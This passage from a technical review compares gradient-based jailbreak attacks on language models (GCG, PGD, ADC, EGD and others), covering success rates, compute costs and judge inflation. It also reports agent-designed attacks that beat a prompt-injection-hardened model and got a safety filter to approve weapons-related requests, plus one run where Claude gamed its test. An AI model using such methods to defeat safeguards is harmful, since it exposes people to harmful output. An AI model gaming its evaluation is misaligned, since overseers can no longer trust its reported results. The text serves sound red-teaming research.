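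The new objective had its most dramatic effect on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breaking, the defensive training described earlier. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 2% of the requests and GCG with the new objective on 23%. Geisler and colleagues then replaced the affirmative target with harmful replies they had already obtained from the undefended Llama 3, and reached 50%. Their project page at the Technical University of Munich summarizes this as an increase from 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only requests on which an attack had already succeeded against the undefended model. If those requests are the 73% in the table, and every other request counts as a failure, the rate on the whole benchmark would be about 37%. The model's replies also often turned repetitive towards the end. The paper has no results for PGD on this defence.

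All of these models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most earlier tests of GCG used models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, and reports successful attacks on one with 20 billion. Results on models of these sizes are little evidence about the far larger models behind commercial chatbots, and attacks using relaxed prompts could scale differently with model size from attacks that swap tokens.

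### Random swaps and better targets

GCG uses the gradient of its loss to propose swaps and the exact loss to select among the resulting candidates. Geisler and colleagues varied these two uses separately on Llama 3. They also replaced the gradient-guided swaps with random ones, which removes GCG's only guidance on which swaps to try.

Random swaps were the worst way to propose candidates, so the gradient does help. But random swaps still beat ordinary GCG by a large margin when the new objective was used to select among them. Using the old gradient to propose swaps and the new objective to select them also worked surprisingly well. Geisler and colleagues suspect that this is because 512 candidates per step are varied enough for the selection to find a good one, regardless of the gradient.

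PGD produces only one new prompt per step, so it has no comparable selection among candidates. The objective can affect only the direction of the step and which past prompt to keep. If most of the benefit comes from selecting among many candidates, GCG has more to gain from a better objective, which fits its larger average improvement. The two Gemma models fit this explanation less well, because PGD gained about as much as GCG on them.

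Some of GCG's gain may also come from changes other than the objective. Once the model's most likely reply is harmful, the new version accepts only candidates that keep it harmful. It also returns the best suffix from the whole search instead of the last one. Ordinary GCG could use a similar rule to choose which suffix to return, with almost no extra computation.

Keeping a fixed target but choosing a better one also improves the attack, and takes less computation. AdvPrefix, a method that Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, searches for openings that the attacked model is likely to produce and that usually lead it to comply. In Geisler and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, GCG with such targets succeeded on 70% of the requests, twice as many as with HarmBench's target and close to the 73% for the new objective. Combining the two gave 81%. Finding the targets took about five minutes per request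 on two H100 processors.

The gap was wider on the version with circuit breaking, where the better fixed targets reached only 14% and the new objective, starting from them, reached 48%. Unlike the 50%, the 48% is not noted as applying only to a subset. So on an ordinary model, much of the affirmative target's weakness comes from its wording, but attacking a model with this defence also requires an objective that adapts during the search.

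Geisler and colleagues did not run PGD with AdvPrefix targets. The combination would be interesting because PGD does not have to generate replies when the target is fixed.

### The cost of generating replies

Scoring the affirmative target takes one forward pass, but the judge can rate a reply only after the model has written it. Generating a 128-token reply takes 128 sequential passes, because each token depends on the ones before it.

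Geisler and colleagues timed the parts of a GCG step on Llama 3 with an H100 processor. The middle column is for short refusals, and the last column is for long, harmful replies.

| Part of the step (times in seconds) | Affirmative target | New objective, refusals | New objective, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing 512 candidates | 1.2 | 1.7 | 8.9 |
| Generating replies | none | 0.5 | 3.4 |
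| Computing the gradient | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Judging replies | none | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Whole step | 1.3 | 2.6 | 13.2 |

Five hundred GCG steps take about 11 minutes with the affirmative target, and between 22 minutes and almost two hours with the new objective. Comparing the candidates still takes the largest share of the time. It takes longer with the new objective because GCG must compute the probability of several replies for every candidate, and these replies can be much longer than the affirmative target.

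The increases in step time mentioned earlier, 9.4-fold for GCG and 33.3-fold for PGD, are averages over attacks on Gemma 2B and Llama 3. PGD's relative increase is larger partly because its ordinary step is so short.

The new objective reduces the speed advantage of a PGD step over a GCG step by a factor of 33.3/9.4, or about 3.5. If both attacks still needed the same number of steps, a tenfold advantage would shrink to less than threefold. The timing results for the affirmative target therefore don't apply to the objective that makes both attacks strongest.

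Geisler and colleagues also plotted success against running time for 50 requests. They ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps, ten times the usual number, to check whether more computation alone would close the gap. On Llama 3, both attacks with the new objective did better than ordinary GCG at most running times. PGD did particularly well on Gemma 2B. But the plot leaves out PGD with the affirmative target, the attack that needs the least computation, so it can't show whether that attack achieves good judged success for its running time. The plot's success rates for PGD also come from a different judge than the benchmark's.

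### Optimizing against one judge and scoring with another

Judges make mistakes, and a search that tries thousands of prompts can find them. An attack that optimizes a judge's rating may find prompts whose replies the judge wrongly rates as harmful, and its success rate under that judge then overstates its strength. This can't happen with the affirmative target, because neither attack uses a judge during the search.

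The REINFORCE experiments allow an estimate of this effect for PGD. To save memory, PGD optimized the ratings of a smaller HarmBench judge based on Mistral 7B, while the Llama 2 13B judge determined the final score. The table gives PGD's mean success rate over the five models, with both judges rating 128-token replies.

| PGD's objective | Mistral judge | Llama judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
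| Affirmative target | 56.2% | 53.2% | 3.0 |
| Ratings by the Mistral judge | 74.4% | 61.8% | 12.6 |

When PGD did not optimize for either judge, the two judges' success rates were nearly equal on average. When PGD optimized the Mistral judge's ratings, that judge counted many successes that the other did not. The largest gap was on Gemma 2B, where the success rate was 96% under the Mistral judge and 70% under the other. Gemma 2B is also the model on which PGD looked so strong in the plot of success against running time, and PGD's success rates in that plot came from the Mistral judge.

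The second judge nevertheless confirms most of the improvement. With replies of 512 tokens, which leave more room for an actual answer, the Llama judge's mean for PGD rises to 70.2%, as in the main results. But both judges come from HarmBench and apply the same definition of harm, so they may share some mistakes, and an unrelated judge might confirm fewer successes.

For GCG, the Llama 2 13B judge both supplied the ratings during the search and scored the results. Geisler and colleagues found that GCG's mean success rate was about the same at 128 tokens (81.0%) as at 512 (79.8%). This shows that the attacks don't depend on the length of the reply, but it doesn't show that another judge would agree. Souly and colleagues found that this judge overrated replies by only 0.01 on average, but no search had optimized those replies against it. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problem in a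 random sample of successful attacks, but in at least one of their printed examples, the visible part of the reply advises the user to stick to legal material.

The final comparison between GCG and PGD is unfair to PGD because only PGD's attacks were scored by a second judge, one they had not been optimized against. On the four models other than Llama 2, GCG leads by an average of 3.5 points, which is less than the amount by which the Mistral judge inflated PGD's scores, so similar inflation could explain the lead. The 34-point gap on Llama 2 is much harder to explain this way, and GCG also led on that model with the affirmative target, when neither attack used a judge.

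## Comparisons by other research groups

Independent tests support the claim that PGD is about as strong as GCG, but none reproduces PGD's tenfold speed advantage. *Claudini* (2026) provides the best evidence. It compared more than 30 published attacks using the same number of arithmetic operations for each, and PGD and GCG ended with almost identical average losses. Several newer attacks did better than both, including some that search over token mixtures and some that swap whole tokens.

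### Adaptive dense-to-sparse optimization

PGD limits how mixed a position may be, and the strength of this limit mostly follows a fixed cycle. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, tie the limit to the attack's progress instead. At each step, their method (ADC) counts the target tokens that the model would still get wrong. If the count is $w$, each position may hold at most

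$$S=e^{w}$$

tokens. With 11 wrong tokens, $S$ is about 60,000, more than Llama 2's whole vocabulary, so there is effectively no limit. With three wrong tokens it is 20, and with none each position holds a single token. $S$ is rarely a whole number, so the limit varies between positions. If $S$ is 1.2, for example, four of 20 positions may hold two tokens and the other 16 only one.

ADC applies the limit by keeping the largest entries at each position, setting the others to zero and rescaling the entries it kept so that they sum to 1. In the worked example for PGD, the gradient step produced (0.9, 0.5, 0.1, −0.2). With a limit of two tokens, ADC turns this into (0.64, 0.36, 0, 0), while the simplex projection gives (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). ADC directly controls how many tokens remain, but its result is not the nearest valid mixture. Like PGD, ADC gets a real prompt by taking the token with the largest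 weight at each position.

Hu and colleagues compared ADC with GCG on 520 harmful requests. Both attacks had 20 free tokens and ran on an A100, and the HarmBench judge scored the replies. ADC ran from 16 starting points at once for up to 5,000 steps, which takes about 240,000 forward passes, or 93% of GCG's 257,000. (The paper prints a figure for GCG that is ten times too high, but its percentages match 257,000.) A variant, ADC+, starts with ADC from eight starting points and, if that fails, runs GCG for another 100 steps from the best result. It needs at most 67% of GCG's computation.

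| Model | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.8% in 20.6 min | 96.2% in 11.1 min | 96.5% in 8.2 min |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 99.4% in 3.0 min | 99.8% in 2.3 min | 99.8% in 1.6 min |
| Zephyr 7B | 98.1% in 13.2 min | 99.8% in 7.9 min | 98.8% in 6.1 min |

The 42-point gain on Llama 2 is large and comes at roughly equal computation. ADC is 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as GCG, and ADC+ is 1.9 to 2.5 times as fast, which are much smaller speedups than Geisler and colleagues claim for PGD.

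Even these ratios depend on when a search stops. On Zephyr, GCG stopped early on only 68.3% of the requests, although the judge counted 98.1% as successes. The stopping test was therefore stricter than the judge, and GCG probably kept searching on many requests after finding a working suffix. ADC stopped early on 92.1% of the requests, so the strict test added less to its running time.

Hu and colleagues also tried to make the models output 574 harmful strings word for word, which tests the search without relying on a judge. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 41.3% of the strings, ADC on 32.6%, and ADC+ on 75.4%. They explain that ADC makes slow progress once the loss is low because its step size is large and fixed. On this model, mixtures were good at finding a promising region, and token swaps were good at completing the search from there.

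The most useful experiment for understanding PGD compares the adaptive limit with fixed ones. The table shows success rates on the harmful requests.

| Tokens allowed per position | Vicuna 1.5 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

On Vicuna, limits of two and three work almost as well as the adaptive one, but on Llama 2, whether the attack works at all depends on the limit. Geisler and colleagues tested their entropy projection only on Vicuna, where it made little difference. Vicuna may have been too easy to attack to show whether controlling the mixtures matters.

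Momentum mattered just as much for ADC, whose optimizer carries 99% of its accumulated direction over from one step to the next. Without momentum, its success rate on Llama 2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%. A tight limit on the number of tokens repeatedly erases small weights, so the search needs momentum to preserve information about which tokens the gradient has favoured.

The ADC+ study did not use PGD as a baseline, but its results can be compared indirectly with those of Geisler and colleagues. On HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours with Llama 2 7B, ADC+ succeeded on 92% and PGD on 17%. Both studies used the benchmark's judge and replies of up to 512 tokens. But ADC+ could use roughly ten times as much computation as PGD's 5,000 steps, so the gap doesn't show which search is more efficient.

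### Regularized relaxation

Embedding-space attacks fail as text attacks because the optimized vectors end up far from any real token. Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, try to prevent this with a penalty. Their method optimizes one free vector $e_i$ per position and adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2$$

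to the loss, where $\bar e$ is the average of all token embeddings and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average is close to zero in the models they tested, so in practice they use weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every vector slightly at each step. At the end, the method replaces each vector with the nearest token.

Unlike PGD, this search uses no simplex or token weights. The penalty discourages extreme vectors but doesn't favour real tokens. In the earlier example with tokens at 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, the point between them farthest from either token. The penalty would bring a vector back from 7 but wouldn't make it settle on 0 or 1.

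Chacko and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty by removing it. The success rate fell from 58.5% to 19.5% on Vicuna, but only from 40.5% to 33% on Llama 2. Without the penalty, the method is close to the embedding-space attack of Schwinn and colleagues followed by a search for the nearest tokens. That combination reached 6% on Llama 2 in the same study, so most of the improvement on that model must come from other differences, such as the optimizer, the initial noise and the step size.

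### Multiplying weights instead of projecting them

Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, tested exponentiated gradient descent (EGD) against PGD and GCG. EGD updates token weights by multiplying them, whereas PGD adds to them.

The PGD example used the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), the gradient (−3, −2, 0, 2) and the learning rate 0.1. Starting from the same values, EGD multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\eta g_i)$, where $g_i$ is the token's slope and $\eta$ the learning rate. The factors are 1.35, 1.22, 1 and 0.82, and the products are 0.810, 0.366, 0.1 and 0. Dividing the products by their sum, 1.276, gives the new weights (0.635, 0.287, 0.078, 0).

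The factors are always positive and the division restores the sum of 1, so every step ends on the simplex. The division is also a projection, but under a different measure of distance. Leaving aside the entropy projection and the Adam optimizer, both methods choose the new weights $p$ on the simplex by balancing the expected fall in loss against the distance from the old weights $q$:

$$\text{PGD: }\min_p\; g\cdot p+\frac{1}{2\alpha}\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2,\qquad \text{EGD: }\min_p\; g\cdot p+\frac1\eta\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

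PGD uses squared distance, while EGD uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures relative changes in the weights. Raising a weight from 0.001 to 0.01 therefore counts as a large change under EGD's measure, even though the absolute difference is tiny.

This makes EGD slower than PGD to raise a token's weight again after lowering it. Multiplication cannot change a weight of zero, so the search has to start with some weight on every token. A very small weight also takes many steps to grow. If one token has a millionth of another's weight, and each step multiplies the smaller weight by $e^{0.1}$ and the larger by $e^{-0.1}$, the two become equal only after about 70 steps. PGD can bring back a token with zero weight in a single step.

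EGD has no entropy projection either. Biswas and colleagues report that the relaxation error remained large when they used PGD's entropy projection, and they add two terms to the loss instead. The first is the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position, which favours single tokens. The second, as printed, rewards entropy and therefore favours mixtures. With two tokens, the combined penalty is lowest at weights of about 0.78 and 0.22, not at a single token. But their plots show that the largest weights increase when they add both terms, so the entropy term's printed sign may be wrong, or the two terms may be weighted differently in practice.

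### A rebuilt PGD with very few steps

Regularized relaxation and EGD come from overlapping teams at Florida State University, and both papers include PGD and GCG as baselines. The baseline scores in the two papers are identical, so they count as one independent test of PGD. The team took 50 requests from each of four collections. An attack counted as successful only if a Llama 3 judge classified the reply as harmful and a separate harm-scoring model scored it above 5.

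| Model | GCG | PGD | Regularized relaxation | EGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.5% | 8.5% | 38.0% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 25.5% | 29.5% | 63.0% | 31.5% |
| Falcon 7B | 47.5% | 25.0% | 54.5% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.5% | 46.0% | 67.0% | 60.0% |
| MPT 7B | 43.0% | 24.5% | 52.0% | 45.5% |
| Mean | 35.8% | 26.7% | 54.9% | 41.6% |

PGD looks weak in the comparison by Chacko and colleagues, which gave every method 250 steps. That is about 128,500 forward passes for GCG but only 750 to 1,000 for PGD, less than 1% as many. At the speed Geisler and colleagues measured on Vicuna, PGD would finish these steps in about nine seconds of amortized time, and their HarmBench experiments gave it 20 times as many steps. Surprisingly, PGD still came close to GCG on Mistral and slightly ahead on Vicuna. However, the table doesn't show how often the models answered the requests without an attack,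 and some of them may have answered many.

Running both methods for the same number of steps also explains most of the speedup claimed by Chacko and colleagues, who describe regularized relaxation as two orders of magnitude faster than GCG. Each step of regularized relaxation takes a forward and a backward pass, whereas a GCG step also checks 512 candidates, so a factor of about 200 follows from the test design. The speed is still useful, since the method also succeeded more often, but the comparison can't show how long GCG would have needed to reach a given success rate.

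Tuning also favoured the new methods. Chacko and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for their own method on each model, from 0.1 to 0.8, but used a step size of 0.01 for PGD on all of them. Biswas and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for EGD in most cases. All gradient-based attacks optimised a suffix of 20 tokens and ran on the same type of processor, so neither suffix length nor hardware explains the differences in results.

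The PGD baseline may also contain errors. Geisler and colleagues had not published their code, so the Florida team rebuilt the method from the paper. The only version of the paper public in October 2024 has the misprinted simplex threshold and, in its pseudocode, the apparently reversed entropy test. Chacko and colleagues say their version gave results consistent with the original findings, which makes a serious error less likely. But a reversed entropy test would explain why Biswas and colleagues found that the projection reduced the relaxation error so little.

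*AdversariaLLM* (2025) tries to solve such problems with shared software. It describes existing implementations as fragmented and often buggy, and introduces a toolbox with twelve attacks and seven benchmark datasets. The toolbox records how much computation each attack uses and gives the same results on each run, which would make a comparison like this one easier to check.

These papers don't compare the two new methods directly. Regularized relaxation scored higher than EGD on all five models under the same criteria, but the later EGD paper leaves it out of the comparison. The EGD paper's claim to outperform three leading attacks is accurate for the three it tested. EGD's lead over GCG is also small on most models, between 2.5 and 10.5 points, and each difference has a standard error of four to five points. A longer paper by Biswas and colleagues adds single suffixes that work on several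 requests and suffixes that transfer to other models, including GPT-3.5.

### Improvements to greedy search

GCG has also improved since 2023, so a relaxed attack that matches the original may still perform worse than a newer version. The improvements reduce computation in different parts of the search.

GCG changes only one token per step. Jia and colleagues combine several of the best swaps from one step, so their method can change several tokens at once while checking few extra candidates. The method is often called I-GCG, but *Claudini* calls it MC-GCG and uses I-GCG for a different method by Li and colleagues.

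Li and colleagues find better candidate swaps by adjusting the gradient used to propose them. In a language model, each layer adds its result to its input, so the gradient can travel back through the layer or straight past it. Their method weakens the part that goes through the layers and needs no additional passes through the model.

TAO-Attack, from 2026, changes how the search ranks candidates. GCG's estimate multiplies the slope by the distance to the new token, so it favours distant tokens, for which the estimate is least reliable. In the earlier four-token example, tokens 2 and 4 lie in the same direction from token 3, and GCG ranks token 4 higher only because it is further away. TAO-Attack first selects tokens by direction alone, so these two rank equally. It then samples from the selected tokens, still giving longer moves a higher probability, so it reduces the bias towards distant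 tokens but doesn't eliminate it. For jailbreaks, the original TAO-Attack also adds a term to the loss that penalises refusals.

Mask-GCG (2025) learns which positions in the suffix matter and removes the others. A shorter suffix reduces the compute needed for each pass and leaves fewer positions to search. Probe Sampling uses a much smaller language model to screen the candidates, so the large model checks fewer of them.

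### Equal computation for every attack

*Claudini* is the only study here that compares all these methods with PGD under a common budget, $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per attack. Each attack has 15 free tokens with which to make the model output ten randomly chosen tokens. The study uses random targets and no harmful requests to separate the quality of the search from tricks specific to jailbreaking.

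The study counts operations with a standard approximation: two per model parameter and token for a forward pass, and four for a backward pass. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 25 tokens of suffix and target, one forward pass takes

$$2\times 7\cdot10^{9}\times 25=3.5\cdot10^{11}$$

operations. The budget therefore covers about 286,000 forward passes, fewer if one includes the tokens of the chat template. That is enough for roughly 550 standard GCG steps or 70,000 PGD iterations, compared with 250 PGD iterations in the Florida test.

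The table below shows average losses on targets that were not used to choose the settings, and lower losses are better. "Tuned GCG" uses settings from an automatic search with 100 trials. The last column shows results for an attack designed by an AI agent.

| Model | GCG | PGD | ADC | TAO | Tuned GCG | Agent's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.62 | 7.12 | 8.62 | 5.16 | 5.32 | 0.27 |
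| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.54 | 6.63 | 3.84 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 6.04 | 4.25 | 2.93 | 3.55 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.88 | 0.27 | 1.51 | 1.68 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 3.64 | 2.57 | 2.88 | 2.72 | 0.77 |
| Mean | 4.43 | 4.44 | 4.47 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 1.85 |

With their default settings, GCG, PGD and ADC rank eighth, ninth and tenth among the published attacks. The differences between their means are negligible, since losses on a single model typically vary by one or two points between targets. The seven attacks ranked above them all search over whole tokens. PGD did best on average among the relaxed methods, and the older GBDA and PEZ did much worse, with mean losses of about 11. The test confirms that PGD improves greatly on earlier relaxations, but not that it uses much less computation than GCG. If PGD needed only a tenth of GCG's computation for the same result, it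 should do clearly better with an equal amount, unless both had stopped making progress.

Some test conditions worked against PGD. Its original loss gives the first target token five times the weight of the last, which helps when a reply has to begin with "Sure", but *Claudini* removes this weighting. Each run also had a single target, so PGD presumably couldn't reuse suffixes from other requests. The four operations counted for a backward pass include computing gradients for the model's weights, which these attacks don't need. With the lower count that Hu and colleagues use, PGD could run about a third more iterations within the same budget. GCG would gain almost nothing, because it rarely computes gradients.

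Attacks that use equal computation can also take different amounts of time, because a GCG step checks hundreds of candidates in parallel, while PGD's iterations have to run one after another. A single PGD search with 70,000 iterations could take much longer than 550 GCG steps, unless it shares the processor with other searches. Geisler and colleagues' speed claim depends on this kind of sharing.

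The losses also show that both attacks were far from succeeding. They must be averages per target token, because even the weakest methods stay below 15 on Llama 2, while guessing evenly among its 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4 per token, or 104 for all ten. At an average loss of 4.4, the probability of producing all ten tokens is around $10^{-19}$. The test therefore compares partial progress on a very hard task. A tie doesn't imply equal success with jailbreaks, where the target is ordinary language and many different replies count as harmful.

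PGD reached a lower loss than GCG on Llama 2, the model on which PGD had its lowest success rate according to the judge in the HarmBench experiments. PGD's search apparently works on this model, so the low success rate may have more to do with the kind of suffix it finds or with the smaller amount of computation it received.

Among the improved greedy methods, TAO has a mean loss of 3.26, Li and colleagues' method 3.43 (3.23 in its best version), MC-GCG 3.88, and Probe Sampling 4.10. Mask-GCG has a mean of 5.62, but only because it did very poorly on Gemma 7B. On average over the other four models, it slightly beat GCG. The study fixed the suffix length, which disabled the token removal that Mask-GCG uses to save computation.

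Tuning GCG reduced its mean loss from 4.43 to 3.26, the same as TAO's with default settings, so tuning an old method can improve results as much as three years of new methods. These gains don't always carry over to other models. The study searched for better settings only on Qwen, and ADC's loss improved there but got much worse on Llama 2, raising its mean to 6.03. The study tuned 25 published methods and then tested the twelve best configurations on new targets. PGD was not among those twelve, so it has no tuned score to compare with GCG's.

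Regularized relaxation also does poorly on this test. Its mean loss of 16.48 is near the bottom of the ranking and worse than uniform guessing, although the method easily beat GCG in its own paper. Random targets may suit it badly, and *Claudini* warns that a low rank doesn't make a method a weak jailbreak attack. Still, this reversal is hard to reconcile with a general advantage over GCG.

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

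*Claudini* mainly tested whether AI agents could design better attacks. An agent received the code and results of the published methods, then wrote a new algorithm, ran it and examined the losses. It repeated this about 100 times. The agents didn't write adversarial prompts themselves. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, and others used GPT-5.5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

On random targets, the best results came from relaxed methods. Claude produced the attack in the last column of the table by combining ADC with Li and colleagues' change to the gradient, then adjusting the settings over dozens of versions. Kimi independently found the same combination. However, Claude's attack did worse than PGD on Llama 2, where tuned GCG had the lowest loss of the methods shown, and worse than ordinary ADC on Gemma 2 2B.

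Claude applied the same change to PGD only once, reaching a loss of 8.66 on Qwen's training targets. The first ADC version had already brought the loss below 1.41, the best value from automatic tuning of published methods. This is some evidence that ADC is the better starting point, but a single attempt can fail because of an unsuitable learning rate.

The agents' attacks also worked on a practical task, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model is supposed to process, such as an email. The goal was to make Meta-SecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, output the single word "Hacked". The agents' best relaxed attack succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned version of a published attack with the same budget. The attacks worked directly on token numbers and didn't check whether the suffix stayed the same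 after conversion to text and back, so some of these suffixes might fail if someone typed them. PGD as Geisler and colleagues describe it includes that check.

Greedy methods did best against a different model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B, a filter that classifies messages as harmful or harmless. The goal was to make it approve 40 requests related to weapons of mass destruction. The best agent-designed attack succeeded on 80% of them, while no published method, including PGD, exceeded 48%. The agent-designed attack swaps tokens as GCG does, merges several good swaps as MC-GCG does, and regularly changes a few tokens at random to escape local optima. In a separate run, Claude combined TAO with another greedy method, but the paper gives that attack's success rate as 75% in one place and 40% in another.

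These gains came mostly from recombining and tuning existing ideas. Claude's best training loss on Qwen was 0.12 when it started with the full collection and 2.12 when it started with only GCG. In one of the safeguard runs, Claude eventually stopped improving the algorithm and began to exploit the test, for example by lengthening the suffix or starting each search from the previous best answer. The training loss fell sharply, but the attacks worked no better on new requests. The comparisons above use separate test targets, which guards against this problem.

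The agents' attacks received far more tuning than most published ones, so their lead doesn't show how much relaxation alone helps. *Claudini* recommends that future papers compare new attacks with baselines tuned in the same way. For PGD, that would mean giving an agent as many attempts to improve it as ADC received, then running both attacks on the same targets with the same budget.

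## What cheaper attacks change in red-teaming and training

Geisler and colleagues name two uses for a faster attack: large-scale testing of models, and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it. A tenfold faster search would help with both, but it would rarely make either one ten times faster overall, because the search is only part of the work.

### The cost of an evaluation

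An evaluation runs one search for every combination of request, model and restart (a new search from a different starting point). If a search takes $t_a$ seconds, and generating and judging the replies takes another $t_j$, the total time is

$$T=\text{requests}\times\text{models}\times\text{restarts}\times(t_a+t_j).$$

Running one search for each of 200 requests on one model would take 3.3 GPU-hours at 60 seconds per search, or 33 GPU-hours at 600 seconds. These search times are illustrative, not measured. Testing ten models with five restarts per request would multiply both totals by 50, to 167 and 1,667 GPU-hours.

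The time for replies and judging is the same for both attacks, so it reduces the advantage of the faster one.

| Replies and judging, per search | Total with 60 s searches | Total with 600 s searches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.3 h | 33.3 h | 10 |
| 30 s | 5.0 h | 35.0 h | 7 |
| 120 s | 10.0 h | 40.0 h | 4 |
| 600 s | 36.7 h | 66.7 h | 1.8 |

A single short reply takes only seconds to generate and judge. The lower rows are realistic when testers generate many long replies per prompt or use a large judge.

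The saving in money is small. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025), a study of adversarial training, gives cost estimates that imply a rate of $1.50 per hour for an A100. At that rate, the searches in the example cost $5 with the fast attack and $50 with the slow one. A company is unlikely to skip a safety test to save $45. The difference matters more to anyone testing many models or every intermediate version of one model, and it matters most when the attack must run thousands of times during training.

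### Who can use a faster gradient attack

PGD requires the model's weights, but an adversary who runs an open model can instead use the embedding-space attack of Schwinn and colleagues or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. A suffix made of real text is necessary only when users can do no more than enter text. PGD is therefore most useful to a developer testing a model before offering it as an online service, or to an outside tester to whom the developer has given the weights.

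Outside testers of a closed model don't have its gradients. They could optimize suffixes on an open model and hope that these transfer, but Zou and colleagues' results with GCG varied enormously between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. There is even less evidence on whether PGD's suffixes transfer. Geisler and colleagues did not try PGD on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and their paper reports no results on transfer to other models. The closest evidence is from Biswas and colleagues, whose exponentiated gradient method also searches over token mixtures and produced some suffixes that worked on GPT-3.5. Relaxation therefore doesn't rule out transfer, but this result doesn't show how often PGD's suffixes would transfer. Adversarial training may make transfer rarer, since Dékány and colleagues found that attacks were harder to transfer when adversarially trained models were involved.

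### More optimization or more replies

A tester can also use computation to send the same prompt repeatedly. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next.

Two attacks from 2024, BEAST and Best-of-N, don't use gradients. BEAST builds a suffix with a beam search, which extends several candidate texts token by token and keeps the best. Its paper's title describes attacks "in one GPU minute". Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request without optimizing them, gets one reply to each, and succeeds if any reply is harmful. It only requires the ability to send prompts, so outside testers can use it on closed models.

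Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between improving a prompt and sampling replies to it. They ran existing attacks on the first 100 requests in HarmBench, saved the prompt from every step, sampled replies to each one, and scored the replies with the StrongREJECT judge. They could then work out what any division of the computation would have achieved. By their count, one GCG step takes as much computation as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens. A 250-step search therefore takes as much as generating 23,000 replies, but the standard procedure generates only one after the search.

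The table shows GCG's success rates with the affirmative target. With 50 replies, an attack counts as successful if at least one of them is harmful.

| Model | 250 steps, 1 reply | 5 steps, 50 replies | 250 steps, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 44% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 46% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 2% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after a compliant opening | 4% | 4% | 52% |

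Sampling 50 replies instead of one increases the computation by about 0.2% and raises the success rate on Gemma from 20% to 87%. Five steps with 50 replies do at least as well on every model as 250 steps with one reply, with about one forty-fifth of the computation. Across all the attacks they tried, Beyer and colleagues report reaching the same success rate with up to 100 times less computation. This reduction is larger than the one claimed for PGD and doesn't require a new search method.

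But the extra optimization does help on some models. On the Llama 2 variant, sampling 50 replies almost never succeeds after five steps, but succeeds on half of the requests after 250 steps. On Llama 3.1, by contrast, sampling 50 replies to the plain request, with no suffix, already succeeded 46% of the time, and sampling 1,000 succeeded 65% of the time. An evaluation that measures an attack's success over many replies therefore needs the same number of replies to the plain request as a baseline.

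Counting only the worst of many replies also makes a false alarm from the judge more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless replies about 40% of the time. Beyer and colleagues chose their judge partly for its low rate of such errors and used human labels to study these errors on part of their data.

They did not test PGD, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If 92 replies take as much computation as a GCG step with 512 candidates, one PGD iteration takes between half and three quarters as much as a reply. The 5,000 iterations in the HarmBench experiments then take as much computation as about 2,700 to 3,600 replies. Sampling 50 replies at the end would add less than 2%, so a tester could combine sampling with PGD. Elapsed time could rise by more than that unless the tester generates the replies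 in large batches.

Beyer and colleagues also found that optimizing with GCG made refusals rarer but did not make the replies that weren't refusals more harmful. They expected this with the affirmative target, but found nearly the same pattern with the REINFORCE objective and could not explain it.

This led Beyer and colleagues to try an objective with no target text. It makes the model as uncertain as possible about the first token of its reply, so that repeated sampling produces varied openings. After five GCG steps on Llama 3.1, sampling 50 replies per request succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 46% for the affirmative target. The objective uses only the first token's probabilities, so PGD could optimize it without generating or judging replies during the search. That would avoid the long iterations that PGD needs with REINFORCE, though they tried the objective only with GCG.

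### Which attacks testers use

In early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues wrote that companies relied on manual red-teaming and that input and output filters were the most common defence in production. A suffix that gets a prompt past the model's refusals can still fail if a filter blocks the prompt or the reply.

Academic tests since then have usually combined several kinds of attack. Dékány and colleagues used GCG, jailbreaks written by people, and four automated methods that rewrite the request, including PAIR, in which a second language model revises the prompt after each failure, and PAP, which paraphrases the request using 40 persuasion strategies. Beyer and colleagues used GCG with both objectives, BEAST, PAIR and a genetic algorithm called AutoDAN. Neither group included PGD, although Stephan Günnemann co-wrote both the PGD paper and the one by Beyer and colleagues. GCG thus remained the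 usual gradient attack in these tests. They don't show which attacks companies now use internally, and the account from early 2024 is too old to settle that.

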